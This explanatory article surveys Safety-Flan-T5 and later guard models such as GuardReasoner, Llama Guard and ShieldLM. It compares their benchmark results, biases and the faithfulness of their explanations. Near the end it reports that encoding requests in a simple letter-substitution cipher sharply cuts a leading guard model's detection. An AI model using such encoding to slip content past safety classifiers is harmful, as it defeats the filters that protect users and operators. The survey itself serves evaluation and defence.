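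Persuasive explanations can also do harm. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people rated GPT-3's explanations as fluent and logically sound, but the explanations could lead them to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. Showing arguments for both verdicts seemed to reduce this risk. A trial of Safety-Flan-T5 should therefore include many texts that the detector gets wrong, because that is where a convincing reason does the most damage.

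### Reasoning before the verdict

The guard model GuardReasoner (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *GuardReasoner*, January 2025) writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict. To create the training data, the researchers gave GPT-4o existing examples with their correct labels and had it write the reasoning steps leading from each example to its label, which produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 steps. In a second stage, they had the trained model answer the same questions several times, selected the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and trained it to prefer the right answers.

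The 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 84.1 across three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step, averaged 78.6, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.3.

Reasoning seems to account for part of this. Without it, the same base model averaged 67.5 after training on all four source datasets, but 78.9 after training on only one of them. Training on the reasoning steps raised the average to 83.3, which is 4.4 points above the better baseline. But GuardReasoner wrote about 260 tokens per query instead of 17 and took 2.6 times as long.

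Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people find labelling mistakes. They showed three annotators GuardReasoner's verdict and reasoning for cases in which it disagreed with the original label. After the annotators corrected the labels, the model's average F1 rose to 91.0. But the annotators reviewed only cases that had been scored as the model's errors. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the annotators may also have accepted some of the model's mistakes because they had read its reasoning. Liu and colleagues call the test a "crude proxy for explainability".

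A guard model's reasoning can be unfaithful even when it comes before the verdict. GPT-4o was given the correct verdicts when it wrote GuardReasoner's training examples, so GuardReasoner learned from justifications of those verdicts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that a guard model's reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the real basis of its decision. *ConsisGuard* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of scoring such models mainly on their final verdicts, and argues for also checking that the reasoning follows the safety policy and that the verdict follows from the reasoning.

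### Comparing the reasons given for different groups

Stated reasons can be useful evidence even if they are unfaithful. Wang and Song (2026) used them in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* to look for double standards. They asked four language models from Chinese developers for a label and a brief reason for 421 HateCheck sentence patterns, each in seven versions that differ only in the group named.

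All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hate against women unusually often. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher.

The reasons the models gave suggested why they missed some sentences about women but caught the same sentences about other groups. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 patterns in which Hy4 missed the version about women and caught others, and in 9 of 16 such patterns for DeepSeek.

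Wang and Song used automatic text patterns to count the contrasts, and the paired sentences are not always equivalent. For example, "that woman" ordinarily refers to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. This difference cannot explain every miss, because Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening."

The researchers then added HateCheck's clearer definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 newly missed cases, Hy4's stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants.

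## How it compares with Perspective API, Llama Guard and later detectors

Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a comment a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. These include toxicity, threat, profanity and flirtation, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The user decides how high a score must be before a comment counts as unsafe.

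Llama Guard screens conversations with chatbots. Meta released the first version in December 2023, the same month InstructSafety appeared. The model reads a user's prompt, or a prompt and the chatbot's response, along with a list of hazards. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found, such as S10 for hate speech. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) credits Llama Guard with pioneering generative guard models, now the dominant kind of detector.

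| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | What the user can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | A comment | A score for each attribute | The threshold for each score |
| Llama Guard | A prompt or response, with a list of hazards | "Safe", or "unsafe" with hazard codes | The list of hazards |
| Safety-Flan-T5 | A text or dialogue, with one instruction | A label, group, passage or reason | The instruction, including the problem to look for |
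| ShieldLM | A request and a chatbot's response, with optional rules | A label, then an analysis | The rules |

Perspective API's attributes mostly concern offensive language, so it tends not to flag immoral conduct described politely. For example, Zhang and colleagues count "Not being there to support your family" as unsafe, and Safety-Flan-T5 flagged it but Perspective API did not. Many forums would not want to remove such a comment, so Safety-Flan-T5's wider range is useful only to some operators.

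### An indirect comparison with Llama Guard

Zhang and colleagues did not test Llama Guard, and nobody appears to have published a direct comparison since, but HateCheck allows an indirect one. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran its 3,728 sentences through Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API in April and May 2025. They tried each system in two settings, one counting any kind of harm and the other only hate. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system judged correctly, calculated from Willats and colleagues' error counts, next to the result for the largest InstructSafety model.

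| System | Hateful | Non-hateful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Flan-T5, 11 billion | 98.6 | 91.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, any harm | 90.1 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate only | 80.7 | 97.3 | 85.9 |
| OpenAI moderation, any harm | 100.0 | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI moderation, hate only | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| Perspective API, any harm | 91.5 | 55.3 | 80.2 |
| Perspective API, hate only | 81.2 | 78.6 | 80.4 |

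The "any harm" setting is closest to the general safety question put to Safety-Flan-T5. In that setting, Llama Guard 3 missed 253 hateful sentences, compared with about 36 for Safety-Flan-T5, but raised fewer false alarms, 61 compared with about 104. Some of those 104 may be insults to individuals, which HateCheck counts as non-hateful. The older and less well-known detector holds up well against Llama Guard 3 on this test, but HateCheck consists of short sentences about hate, and Llama Guard's main job is to screen requests to chatbots and their responses.

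False alarms from OpenAI's service fell from 413 to 23 when the researchers counted only its hate categories. Safety-Flan-T5 might also have raised fewer if Zhang and colleagues had asked it specifically about hate, but they did not try this on HateCheck.

Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, and they ran the comparison to present their own system, the Contextual Policy Engine, which looks up the relevant parts of a written policy before judging a text. The engine reached 98.4% accuracy on HateCheck. Willats and colleagues then tested how easily an operator could change the rules. They wrote 1,380 new sentences about Trump voters, furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people, and added the three groups to the engine's policy. The engine's F1 was 0.972 on the new sentences, while Llama Guard's fell from 0.887 to 0.420 in the hate-only setting.

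That fall is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard detects hate, because its instructions did not cover the new groups. Operators can edit the list of hazards in Llama Guard's input, although Willats and colleagues argue that users of the other systems have little control over whom they protect. A fairer test would have added the three groups to that list as well.

Editing a policy can also have side effects. When the researchers removed furries from their engine's list of protected groups, it stopped flagging attacks on furries, as intended. But it also caught fewer attacks on Trump voters, 86% instead of 94%.

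### Perspective API's changing scores and its closure

Perspective API correctly labeled 48.2% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences in the 2021 results that InstructSafety used, and 55.3% or 78.6% in 2025, depending on the setting. Differences in settings may explain part of the change, but Jigsaw has also updated the model. It does not number the versions, so researchers cannot go back to the one an earlier paper used.

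*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* measured how Perspective API's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 99,000 text openings that its creators scored with the API in 2020. When the researchers rescored the same texts in February 2023, the average toxicity score was 34% lower. The scores for every other attribute had also changed, with some of the largest changes in threats and severe toxicity. A chatbot tested in 2023 would therefore have looked less toxic than one tested in 2020, even if both had written the same words.

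Perspective API will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun InstructSafety's comparisons with it or try other thresholds unless someone has kept the scores.

### ShieldLM and its rules

The CoAI group released its next detector, ShieldLM, in 2024. In the ShieldLM paper, Zhang, Lu and colleagues criticize InstructSafety and Llama Guard for limited customizability and a lack of good explanations. They test Llama Guard but not Safety-Flan-T5, so their results do not show how much the group improved on its own earlier detector.

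ShieldLM judges a chatbot's response to a user's request, in English or Chinese. Annotators labelled about 14,400 responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial response, they wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. Suppose a user expresses a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject. A strict rule might require the chatbot to correct the prejudice, while a loose rule might only forbid agreeing with it.

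An operator can give ShieldLM a list of rules, most of which will not apply to any one response, so about half of its training samples include irrelevant rules. In tests on controversial cases, ShieldLM gave the verdict that the rule required 88.6% of the time under loose rules and 93.4% under strict ones. GPT-4 scored 87.1% and 50.0%, so it was often too lenient when the rule was strict.

Aegis Guard and Qwen3Guard have ways of handling borderline text that Safety-Flan-T5 lacks. Liu and colleagues describe two versions of Aegis Guard that Nvidia trained. The defensive version treats text in the "needs caution" category as harmful, and the permissive version treats it as harmless. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, returns "controversial" as a third label and leaves the decision to the operator. Users can name a problem for Safety-Flan-T5 to look for, but Zhang and colleagues did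 not train it to apply a stricter or looser standard to the same problem.

### Explanations as training material

GPT-4 wrote the analyses in ShieldLM's training data after seeing the human labels and rules. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the model without these analyses, its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points on the four test sets. ShieldLM gives its label before its analysis, so the benefit must come from what the model learns in training.

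The researchers also tried putting the analysis first. Accuracy fell on all four test sets, with the largest drop, 15.6 points, on DiaSafety, the set of chatbot replies that InstructSafety also used. They suggest that the base model could not reproduce GPT-4's analyses accurately enough, so its own flawed analyses led to errors. GuardReasoner did benefit from reasoning first, so the better order probably depends on the base model and the training data.

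The group also checked 200 of ShieldLM's analyses by hand and found most of them reasonable and consistent with the labels. The check was modest, but InstructSafety had no similar check of its explanations.

### Why the DiaSafety scores do not match up

On DiaSafety, ShieldLM classified 71.6% of replies correctly, compared with 67.8% for GPT-4, 64.0% for Llama Guard and 55.8% for Perspective API. These percentages can't be compared directly with the average F1 of 83.0 that Safety-Flan-T5, an older detector, scored on the same dataset, because accuracy and F1 measure different things.

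ShieldLM classified each reply as safe or unsafe overall and had not been trained on DiaSafety, whereas Safety-Flan-T5 checked for one named problem at a time and had been trained on DiaSafety for other tasks. Accuracy and F1 can also differ widely for the same verdicts, and converting between them requires the underlying counts.

The comparison between ShieldLM and Llama Guard on DiaSafety needs care because the detectors received different inputs. ShieldLM and GPT-4 received extra rules that the researchers had summarized for the dataset. Llama Guard received only a slightly adapted list of hazards, and Perspective API received the replies without the messages before them. Without the extra rules, ShieldLM's accuracy was 65.0%, one point above Llama Guard's. Most of its lead on this dataset therefore comes from its ability to use detailed rules, which is an advantage for an operator willing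 to write them.

*SAFETY-J* (2024) presents a later detector that writes a critique of each response. With 7 billion parameters, it roughly matched the 14-billion-parameter ShieldLM on DiaSafety and beat it on the other test sets. The paper attributes these results to broader training data, which InstructSafety also relied on.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Flan-T5 may still make biased judgments, even though they added harmless sentences to its training data. Later detectors have addressed some of its other limitations.

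InstructSafety covers privacy thinly, and none of its six default problems mentions it. A user could ask about privacy by name, but the model would have had little training on it. The InstructSafety paper recommends adding examples of new problems as they arise. ShieldLM has a category for privacy and property, so its annotators at least looked for such cases.

The detector is also limited by its reliance on its annotators' values. ShieldLM partly addresses this by letting an operator write rules that set a different standard. But it still depends on its annotators wherever no rule applies, and its crowd workers all came from China. Even within that group, the labels in its test set were consistent only about 78% of the time.

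Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that ShieldLM may also fail where a verdict requires professional knowledge, such as whether the steps of a biology experiment are safe. Safety-Flan-T5 probably has the same limit.

### Guard models in 2026

Bassani and Sanchez's GuardBench, an early large-scale comparison of guard models, tested 13 models on 40 datasets in 2024. Most were versions of Llama Guard or older moderation classifiers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 79,331 English texts. *TRACE*, published a few months later, tested 18 models on English and Chinese prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request. Neither of these two later benchmarks includes Safety-Flan-T5.

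The table shows how five models in both benchmarks did on prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe texts missed (Harsh and colleagues) | Safe texts flagged (Harsh and colleagues) | F1 (Harsh and colleagues) | F1 (*TRACE*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 16 | 46 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 26 | 41 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 55 | 26 | 58.6 | 49.4 |
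| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 67 | 27 | 46.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard, 20 billion | 75 | 21 | 38.0 | 87.0 |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard comes first, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe texts. It ranks first only because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted that label as safe, the model would have missed 53% of unsafe texts and ranked tenth.

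GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model, missed three-quarters of the unsafe texts in one benchmark and came close to the top in the other, probably because the two benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. About 85% of Harsh and colleagues' texts, including all of the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts. Their labels are based on old Perspective scores, and a text counts as unsafe if it scores above 0.5 on any of seven attributes. The benchmark therefore largely measures how closely a guard model agrees with Perspective API as it was in 2020.

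This probably also explains much of Llama Guard's poor result. It missed 88% of the texts that the benchmark labels as profanity, but its list of hazards doesn't include swearing. It missed only 19% of the texts about violence and 19% of those about suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard is a poor choice for keeping a forum polite, but the 67% overall miss rate exaggerates its weakness as a filter for dangerous requests.

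Three language models assigned the labels in *TRACE* by majority vote, so a guard model may do well partly because it makes the same mistakes as those three. The results still show progress since InstructSafety. The first Llama Guard reached an F1 of 39.9 on prompts, while the best model, PolyGuard, reached 91.2. Meta's later versions improved to 73.1 by Llama Guard 3, then fell to 66.5 with Llama Guard 4.

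Even the strongest models are easy to evade in some ways. When users encoded their requests, for example with a simple letter-substitution cipher, PolyGuard's F1 on chatbot responses fell from 84.2 to 29.9.

### Which current guards explain themselves

Three of the 18 models in *TRACE* explain their verdicts: Octopus, GPT-OSS Safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard. *TRACE* tests whether their explanations pick out the words that made a text unsafe, using the same kind of word overlap as InstructSafety's test of highlighted passages. YuFeng-XGuard did best, with a token F1 of only 11.7% on prompts and 13.7% on responses.

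Safety-Flan-T5 scored about 71% on its own test, but it had trained on that dataset's highlights and only had to copy out words. The newer models wrote free-form explanations, and every word that was not in the reference passage lowered their score. Still, a moderator who wants to see the offending words might be better served by a model that, like Safety-Flan-T5, has a separate task for finding them.

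### What is available to download

The InstructSafety paper links to a GitHub repository, and its first author, Zhang, also links to code for it from his personal website. The group does not appear to have published the trained weights of Safety-Flan-T5 on the usual model-sharing sites, so anyone who plans to use the detector would have to train it again unless the repository includes the weights. The 39 datasets are public, but the authors say only that their terms allow academic use, so a company would need to check each licence.

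ShieldLM is easier to obtain because its weights are on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The page for *ShieldLM-14B-qwen* lists an MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

A search for Safety-Flan-T5 will likely turn up two Salesforce models, safety-flan-t5-small and safety-flan-t5-base. Both are built on smaller versions of Flan-T5 than Zhang and colleagues used. They take input in a different format, as a question about whether a text is "safe or unsafe", and their licence forbids commercial use. InstructSafety's test results do not apply to them.
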